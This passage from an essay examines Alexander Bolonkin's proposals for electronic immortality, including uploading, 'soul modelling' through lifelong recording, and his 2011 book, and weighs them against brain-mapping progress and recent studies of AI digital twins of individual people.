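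Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, defend copying against the common view that you would survive if devices replaced your neurons one at a time, but not if someone froze your brain, sliced it, scanned it and built a new one from the scan. Both work for organizations that promote brain preservation or uploading. They link the two procedures through a third, in which tiny devices learn to imitate every neuron and then all take over at once.

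Wiley and Koene suppose that the scan and the switch happen at the same moment and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. The new brain might be in your skull or across the room, and they see no reason why its position should decide whether you live or die. They next compare the sudden switch with slower and slower replacements, and argue that speed shouldn't decide it either. By their argument, you survive either all three procedures or none of them, so anyone who expects to survive Moravec's robot surgeon should also expect to survive the scan.

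That helps Bolonkin, but only conditionally, because all three procedures could fail. Someone who thinks survival requires gradual change can also reject the step from slow to instant replacement. Wiley and Koene mostly set aside the case that troubled Bolonkin's readers, in which the original lives on. They do point out that gradual replacement could also leave an original intact, so the possibility of a second candidate can't count only against copying. They also cite the philosopher Derek Parfit, who used cases of divided brains to argue that duplication leaves the question of identity unresolved rather than settling it in favor of the original.

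Their distinction between identity and survival suggests a better version of the sleep argument. An eighty-year-old may remember nothing of being ten, and by some definitions shares no identity with that child, yet nobody would say that the child died. Perhaps Bolonkin meant that we already survive a good deal of change, so we should not demand perfect sameness from a chip. That is reasonable, but copying a person still leaves two people, and a transfer that leaves the original behind is not "just a move". A more recent paper, Alexey Turchin's *Digital Immortality* (2018), treats this problem, which Bolonkin assumed he had solved, as still open. Turchin thinks a future AI could reconstruct a dead person from the traces they left, and that this would be a form of immortality if the AI also solved personal identity "in a copy-friendly way".

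In *The Simulation That Failed*, Cogburn and Cogburn reject the assumption behind all these proposals, that a mind is a pattern that can be copied. They base their case on a tiny worm, which should be far easier to upload than a human.

### A hundred million years of paradise

A reporter from the newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty* worried that electronic life would be joyless, and sent Bolonkin an old Soviet joke to illustrate this. A man applying to join the Communist Party promises to give up drinking, smoking and other women. When the committee asks whether he would also die for the Party, he says yes, to hell with a life like that.

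Bolonkin promises that e-men will keep their emotions and will be able to record them separately, amplify them and sell them to one another. A buyer could feel what a champion, a dictator or an animal feels. He expects the law to limit these pleasures, as it limits drugs, because he thinks progress would otherwise stop.

Bolonkin also thinks this virtual paradise will last a very long time. Chips run at more than two billion cycles a second, while a brain takes a twentieth of a second to react to a change, so he says one year on Earth will equal 100 million years in the virtual world.

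The arithmetic is correct, since two billion divided by twenty is 100 million, but Bolonkin compares one tick of a chip's clock with a whole act of perception, and a chip can do very little in one tick. He puts the brain's power at a trillion operations a second, so a twentieth of a second of human experience takes 50 billion operations. A 2 GHz chip that performed one operation per tick would need 25 seconds for them. By his own figures, a soul on that chip would live 500 times more slowly than a person and experience about 17 and a half hours of paradise for each year on Earth. To get his 100 million years, he would need a machine 100 million times as powerful as the brain.

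Bolonkin recognizes that people who can build a heaven for stored souls could also build a hell. He hopes that civilized countries will develop the technology first and forbid the torture of souls, as they forbid the torture of criminals. He also sees a benefit for justice: investigators will be able to examine a soul's consciousness and see everything it did, so courts will no longer make mistakes. This is a strange thing for a former political prisoner to welcome. He doesn't ask who would be allowed to look, or what they might count as a crime.

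### How to build a mind

Bolonkin thought AI research had taken the wrong path from the start, because researchers wrote programs to handle particular problems. He wanted a program that would develop itself, as a child does over about twenty years. In 1998 he proposed principles for such a program: it should pursue the goal of its existence, study everything outside itself, build a model of that environment and predict the results of its actions. It should then act, and use what happened to correct both the model and its later actions.

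These principles are sensible and look like a control engineer's work, since an autopilot also runs a loop of predicting, acting and correcting. Bolonkin complains that everyone refused to understand them. But researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring, were already building such systems in the early 1990s. The first principle is the hard one. Bolonkin says the goal of humanity's existence is to create the Supreme Mind, but a program couldn't measure its progress against that.

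Bolonkin also opposed copying the brain's methods. He argued that people learned to fly with fixed wings and propellers after failing with flapping wings, and that they travel on wheels rather than mechanical legs. This position is hard to reconcile with the first essay, where his evidence for progress is that researchers were modelling neurons.

Bolonkin was most clearly wrong about language. He complained that researchers had put great effort into the peculiarities of human speech, and thought some of this work was useless to an electronic mind. He expected E-men to have their own electronic language, and compared making a computer speak ours to making a person answer an alien in Mayan. The leading AI systems of 2026 grew out of models of human language. Their developers first trained them to predict the next piece of text in enormous collections of human writing, and the models learned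 much of what people had written about the world. Bolonkin treated language as an awkward way for a machine to communicate and missed how much a machine could learn from it. He was right, though, that learning would beat hand-written rules, and developers now also train these models by letting them act and rewarding good results, which is closer to the loop he described.

Bolonkin imagines an electronic visitor testing a human to show how unfair it is to judge one kind of mind by another's tasks. The human must multiply 53,758,210,967 by 146, divide by 50, subtract 968,321 and take the hyperbolic sine, a function that grows exponentially. Bolonkin says that a computer would give the correct result in less than a second. But the answer has about 68 billion digits before the decimal point, and a computer using ordinary arithmetic would report an error, though this mistake doesn't undermine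 his general point.

Bolonkin again uses a dictatorship as his model of the mind. The dictator sets problems, ministries and departments work on them with their own databases, and the dictator chooses among the solutions they propose. Similarly, when a man crosses a busy road, lower parts of his brain work out the speed and distance of the cars, and he is aware only of the decision. Bolonkin wanted to build such a system with many chips working in parallel. He hoped the military would pay for it, since the Pentagon was already funding research on drones that could find and destroy targets by themselves.

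Bolonkin uses the same picture to explain how to get a soul out of a brain. He compares the brain to a state with ten billion citizens. Questioning each one would be pointless, and it would be easier to send "intelligence officers" to tap the government's channels, since the government can call up any record it needs. But neuroscientists have not found a central office in the brain through which all its memories pass, and much of what a person knows, such as how to ride a bicycle, is never reported to anyone. Bolonkin also mentions, in a single sentence, a way to avoid going into the brain, which is to record all of a person's inputs and outputs.

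## Recording a life to rebuild a person, and the 2011 book

In "Breakthrough to Immortality", the last of the four essays, Bolonkin proposes a method he calls soul modelling. He would record everything a person sees, hears, says and does, and build the electronic person from the recording, leaving the brain alone. He says people can start immediately, and he was right about the recording.

### Why Bolonkin gave up on scanning

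Bolonkin compares reading a brain to reading a running computer chip. The chip has millions of elements that change state millions of times a second, so the first reading is out of date by the time someone has taken the last. Neurons also change constantly. He says that to read them all at the same instant, scientists would have to put a microelectrode into every one, which would destroy the brain before they had finished.

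This is a good argument against reading a living brain. No method has yet captured every electrical pulse in more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in worms, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). But Bolonkin assumes that a person's memories are in the brain's momentary electrical state. They probably aren't, because patients revived from severe hypothermia still have their memories. Lasting memories seem to depend on physical structure, especially the connections between neurons, and chemicals can preserve much of that structure after death. Researchers can then slice the dead person's brain, which also destroys it, and take as long as they like to photograph the slices.

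His numbers also make the task look easier than it is. He gives the brain 15 billion neurons with about ten connections each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, so he may have been using an old count of the cortex alone. His figure for connections is much further off, since the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, has about 164 trillion, or roughly 10,000 per neuron.

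The largest piece of human brain mapped in this much detail is a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. The images take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) and show about 16,000 cells. When the data were first released, people had fully checked only 104 of these cells, at more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, checking a whole brain would take about 150 million working years, although AI is quickly reducing the need for human checkers.

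Work on small animals' brains is much further along. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far, with about 166,000 neurons. Such a map isn't enough to recreate a working brain, because researchers can't yet reliably infer a neuron's behavior from its structure. Scientists quoted a few months earlier in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* thought full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish could be three to eight years away, and a human one "likely a few decades away".

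Some projects with similar names have different goals. Stanford University plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours per person, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The scans can't show individual neurons, so this twin would not contain any volunteer's memories in the sense Bolonkin needed.

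Bolonkin's second objection to modelling neurons is that it would produce a new artificial mind, whereas he wants to save one "concrete person". This is right about a model of brains in general, but it might not apply to a model of a particular person's brain wiring. He had reported such a copy in the story of Sid, which can't be true if reading a living brain is impossible, as he now says.

### How soul modelling works

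Bolonkin starts from equipment that was already cheap. Video recorders were as small as a penny and microphones as small as a grain. Other sensors could measure breathing, pulse, blood pressure, sweating and movement, and he thought these would reveal emotions such as joy, grief and anxiety, much as a lie detector does. His procedure is roughly this:

1. A person wears a camera and microphone on the forehead and sensors on the body.
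2. The devices record everything the person sees, hears, says and does, and how the body reacts.
3. At the end of each day, the person copies the recording from a small memory card to a hard drive at home.
4. Photographs, diaries, documents and the person's own recollections fill in the years before the recording began.
5. After death, the recording becomes the memory of an E-man.

Ideally, recording would begin when a child first becomes aware of "I". Older people would get only a partial recovery, which Bolonkin calls "better than nothing". He expected mass production to lower the price to about $300–1,000. A password would protect intimate moments, and the owner could delete them or switch the camera off. The owner could also unlock a moment to prove an alibi.

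Bolonkin doesn't calculate how much storage a life would need. As a rough estimate, a camera recording modest-quality video for 16 hours a day at one megabit a second would produce 7.2 gigabytes a day, or about 210 terabytes in 80 years. Bolonkin says that recording separate pictures instead of continuous video, and sound only when there is some, would cut the total by "tens of times". A twentyfold reduction would leave about 10 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

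A real attempt needed more storage. For *NextMe-800*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded one volunteer's life through camera glasses for 126 days. They kept one picture a second, as Bolonkin suggested, but made each one sharp enough to read the text on a phone. The 795.5 hours of recording took up 8.5 terabytes. Eighty years at that quality would take about 5 petabytes, which is expensive but possible, and storage has become much cheaper since Bolonkin wrote.

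Recording without gaps was harder. The volunteer averaged 6.3 hours a day, about 40% of waking time, and 18 days have no recording. The camera also filmed other people, a privacy problem that a password doesn't solve, so the researchers masked faces and altered voices. Bolonkin could not have done that, because he considered a person's relationships with family, friends and enemies an important part of the soul.

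### Memories and ways of deciding

Bolonkin divides the soul into two parts. The first is memory, which he says is very large and fairly constant. The second is the person's methods of using those memories to make decisions, which he says are small and always changing. The camera captures the first part. He imagines a "meticulous reader" asking about the second, and gives two answers.

His first answer is that the E-man can work out what to do from what the person did in similar situations. His second answer is that the E-man won't need the person's methods. It will have a gigantic store of knowledge, find the right answer faster than its biological prototype, and leave out actions and emotions that arose "under bad conditions".

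The second answer gives up the aim of the whole essay, because an E-man that makes decisions by its own better methods is a new mind with access to someone else's recordings. The second part's small size also doesn't make it less important. A chess program takes up much less space than a library of all the games it has played, but the program is still needed to play a new game.

The recording also isn't quite the first part. Two sisters may remember the same funeral very differently, even if cameras on their foreheads would have filmed nearly the same thing. What people forget and what they keep returning to are a large part of what distinguishes them from one another, but Bolonkin considers it an advantage that the electronic memory would never forget.

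In their short 2000 paper *Digital Immortality*, Microsoft researchers Gordon Bell and Jim Gray distinguished one-way from two-way immortality. One-way immortality means preserving your ideas and passing them on to the future. In two-way immortality, at least part of you goes on learning and can communicate with the future. They thought two-way immortality would be possible within this century. Bolonkin's equipment provides the one-way kind, and the step to the two-way kind depends on his first answer, that past behaviour is enough to recover how someone decides.

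Alexey Turchin, who wrote a much more detailed plan for reconstructing people from their records, thinks passive recording is not enough. He also wants people to take tests, describe themselves and make art, because a few well-chosen facts may predict a person better than years of video. He mentions a man called Shields who wrote a diary entry every five minutes for decades. The diary came to 35 million words but only 180 megabytes, about as much space as 24 minutes of the modest video described above. Turchin ranks the idea as plan C, after extending life and freezing the dead, whereas Bolonkin offered it as the solution.

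### AI models that imitate particular people

Researchers can now partly test Bolonkin's first answer by giving an AI model one person's real answers and asking it to answer new questions as that person would. People do not always repeat their own answers, so researchers often divide the model's accuracy by how accurately the person repeats their answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes this scale, on which a score of 100% means that the model predicts people's answers as well as their own earlier answers do.

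*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports quite high accuracy in two projects that modelled individual people. Park and colleagues built models from interviews and surveys, and these matched people's answers to a general survey of American attitudes 86% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. The other project, Twin-2K-500, collected more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans, on subjects including personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. Its models were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% of the human benchmark, but they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers examined.

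These figures can overstate how well a model captures an individual, because it can get many answers right with no information about that person. To check for this, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 people, about 870 words each on average. The models had to fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person, first with the posts and then without them.

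The posts helped only in some cases. On openness, which the questionnaire scores from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.50 points with the posts and 0.58 without them. For the quarter of people who were least open, it was off by about 1.1 points even with the posts. Models often gave unusual people answers close to the average, so a good average score can hide large errors for those people. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and 870 words is tiny compared with a lifetime of video, so these results are weak evidence of how well Bolonkin's method could eventually work.

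The recordings by Meng and colleagues are much closer to what Bolonkin proposed. They used AI to turn the video into written descriptions of events, from actions lasting a few seconds to activities lasting more than half an hour. They chose 1,000 points in this record and 500 in a week-long recording of six other people, and had AI models predict what the person would do next at each point. Each model made three predictions, and only the best one counted, on a scale where 0 meant chance and 1 meant a perfect match.

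The best model scored 0.34 at predicting the next event. Assuming that the person would repeat the last thing they did scored 0.19. For the next ten events, the best model scored 0.19 and repetition 0.14.

As the researchers supplied more of a person's history, predictions of small actions soon got worse. Predictions of larger activities improved at first, then stopped improving. A system that could search the person's earlier records did no better than the best models that saw only the last 50 events. These results cast some doubt on Bolonkin's belief that a longer recording would produce a more accurate copy.

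This is the nearest thing to a trial of soul modelling so far, and its models were far from recovering how one person decides what to do next. The result has limits, though. The models predate GPT-6, they worked from written descriptions rather than from the video, and nobody trained them on this person's life. Some of what people do is also close to random. The volunteer might have done badly at the same test, and there is no human score for comparison. It is also possible to know people well and still fail to predict when they will pick up their phones.

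### Predicting a person and being that person

A machine that predicted a man almost perfectly, even better than his wife could, might still not be him. His wife may know exactly what he will order, what he will complain about and how he will vote, but she doesn't become him by knowing it.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If you asked it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain state. An emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

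Bolonkin's recording contains much more than a diary does, and an E-man built from it could correctly answer many questions about the past. But it would have the same trouble with thoughts the person never expressed, which make up much of most people's lives, so by this definition soul modelling produces a simulation.

Whether that is good enough depends on what you count as survival. Turchin suggests two standards. The strict one requires the copy to differ from you by less than you change overnight, which he estimates as 99.9% similarity in behaviour. The mild one allows the copy to have lost as much as you would by forgetting the past year, as long as your friends would recognize it and you would recognize yourself in it. These are sensible standards for a likeness, but they don't answer the objection that a copy might be somebody else. The objection is particularly strong against soul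 modelling, since someone could build the E-man while the person was still alive and wearing the camera.

Recording a life still has some value. It is fairly cheap and doesn't harm the brain, and families might want the recording even if nobody ever builds an E-man. If reconstruction becomes possible, people who left good records will have a better chance of being rebuilt.

### A milder ending

Bolonkin ends this essay much more gently than the one from 1999, in which humanity had to leave "with dignity". He expects people to become electronic gradually and mostly by choice. As in the 2004 essay, old people transfer first, and biological and electronic people live side by side for a time. Eventually the advantages of being electronic become so obvious that most of the rest transfer too. Some governments may ban the transfer, but he doubts that many people will still object when their parents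 or children are dying.

Bolonkin predicts that a few people will refuse immortality and live in special enclaves. He says they will have no industrial power or higher education and will "begin to degrade". People who must choose between immortality and such an enclave are not choosing very freely.

He also expects electronic society to be nearly free of crime, because E-men will not need food, shelter, sex or money. He says that biological people spend almost all their effort on staying alive (99% in one part of the essay and 99.99% in another) and that their history is mostly wars, tyranny and fraud. He answers the objection that E-men will lack love and kindness by saying that kindness has played a very small role in human history.

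This doesn't fit well with soul modelling. The recording is meant to preserve a particular person, including their feelings, wishes and enemies. A faithful copy of a tyrant would still want power, even if it no longer needed food. Bolonkin also thinks E-men will probably unite in a single "hyper-brain", and he doesn't explain what would then be left of the person he set out to save.

### The 2011 book

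Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, published Bolonkin's *Universe, Human Immortality and Future Human Evaluation* in December 2011. "Evaluation" is presumably a mistake for "Evolution". The book has 156 pages, with sixteen chapters and three appendices. Judging by the contents list and the publisher's description, the four essays form its core.

| Chapter in the 2011 book | Matching essay |
|---|---|
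| 8. The Advent of the Non-Biological Civilization | The 1999 essay, whose subtitle begins with the same words |
| 9. The Beginning of Human Immortality | The 2004 essay |
| 10. What are Science, Soul, Paradise, and Artificial Intelligence? | "Science, Soul, Paradise, and Artificial Intelligence" |
| 11. Real Breakthrough to Immortality | "Breakthrough to Immortality" |

Chapter 11 is the closest match. It repeats all eight of the essay's section headings almost word for word and in the same order, including "Brief Description of Previous Works by the Author", although three of those works are now the preceding chapters. The visible changes are the word "Real" in the title and a summary at the end.

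Bolonkin added a good deal around this core. The first three chapters are mostly about astronomy and physics, from stars to quarks. The next four discuss what God, the soul, the self and happiness are. Two chapters on God as humanity's goal follow the reprinted essays. One of them, "Setting God in a Computer-Internet Net", has nearly the same title as an article he had already mentioned in "Breakthrough", so it may not be new either. A chapter on personhood outlines proposed laws that would apply equally to humans, AI and E-beings. This looks like the most promising addition, since the essays contain little about what electronic and biological people would owe each other.

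The publisher's description repeats three claims from the essays: that the soul is only the information in a person's head, that Bolonkin has a "new unique method" for moving the main part of it to chips without damaging the brain, and that an electronic civilization will replace humanity. The method was no longer new in 2011, since Moravec had described his portable mimic in 1988 and Bell and Gray's paper dated from 2000. The description also calls the consequences of Bolonkin's law "disastrous", but according to the title of chapter 12, humankind's natural purpose is to become God. Bolonkin had held both views since the 1990s.

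### Reception and the 2019 proposal

Bolonkin found his most sympathetic audience in Russia. In May 2011, the 2045 Initiative, a Russian project that aims for cybernetic immortality by 2045, consulted him as one of its experts and presented his ideas under the headline "E-beings: From a Sick Head to an Artificial Body". By early 2018, Turchin thought the project's activity had slowed. Dubrovsky also took Bolonkin seriously enough to dispute his forecast.

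Others who worked on the same idea seem to have paid Bolonkin little attention. When Turchin introduces the history of reconstructing people from records, he goes back to Saint Augustine and Rousseau and names Bell and Gray, Kurzweil and several others, but not Bolonkin. The omission is striking because Turchin is Russian and was writing about almost the same method. Bolonkin had published the idea mainly on his own website and at the back of an engineering book, where few people interested in the subject would have looked.

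In 2019, the year before he died, Bolonkin also proposed reconstructing people who had died long ago. This gives up the main strength of soul modelling, which was that the person would still be alive to record. A famous writer may leave thousands of letters, but most people who lived before photography left no more than a line or two in a parish register. Countless different people would fit such a record, so there would be no way to check whether a reconstruction was the right person.
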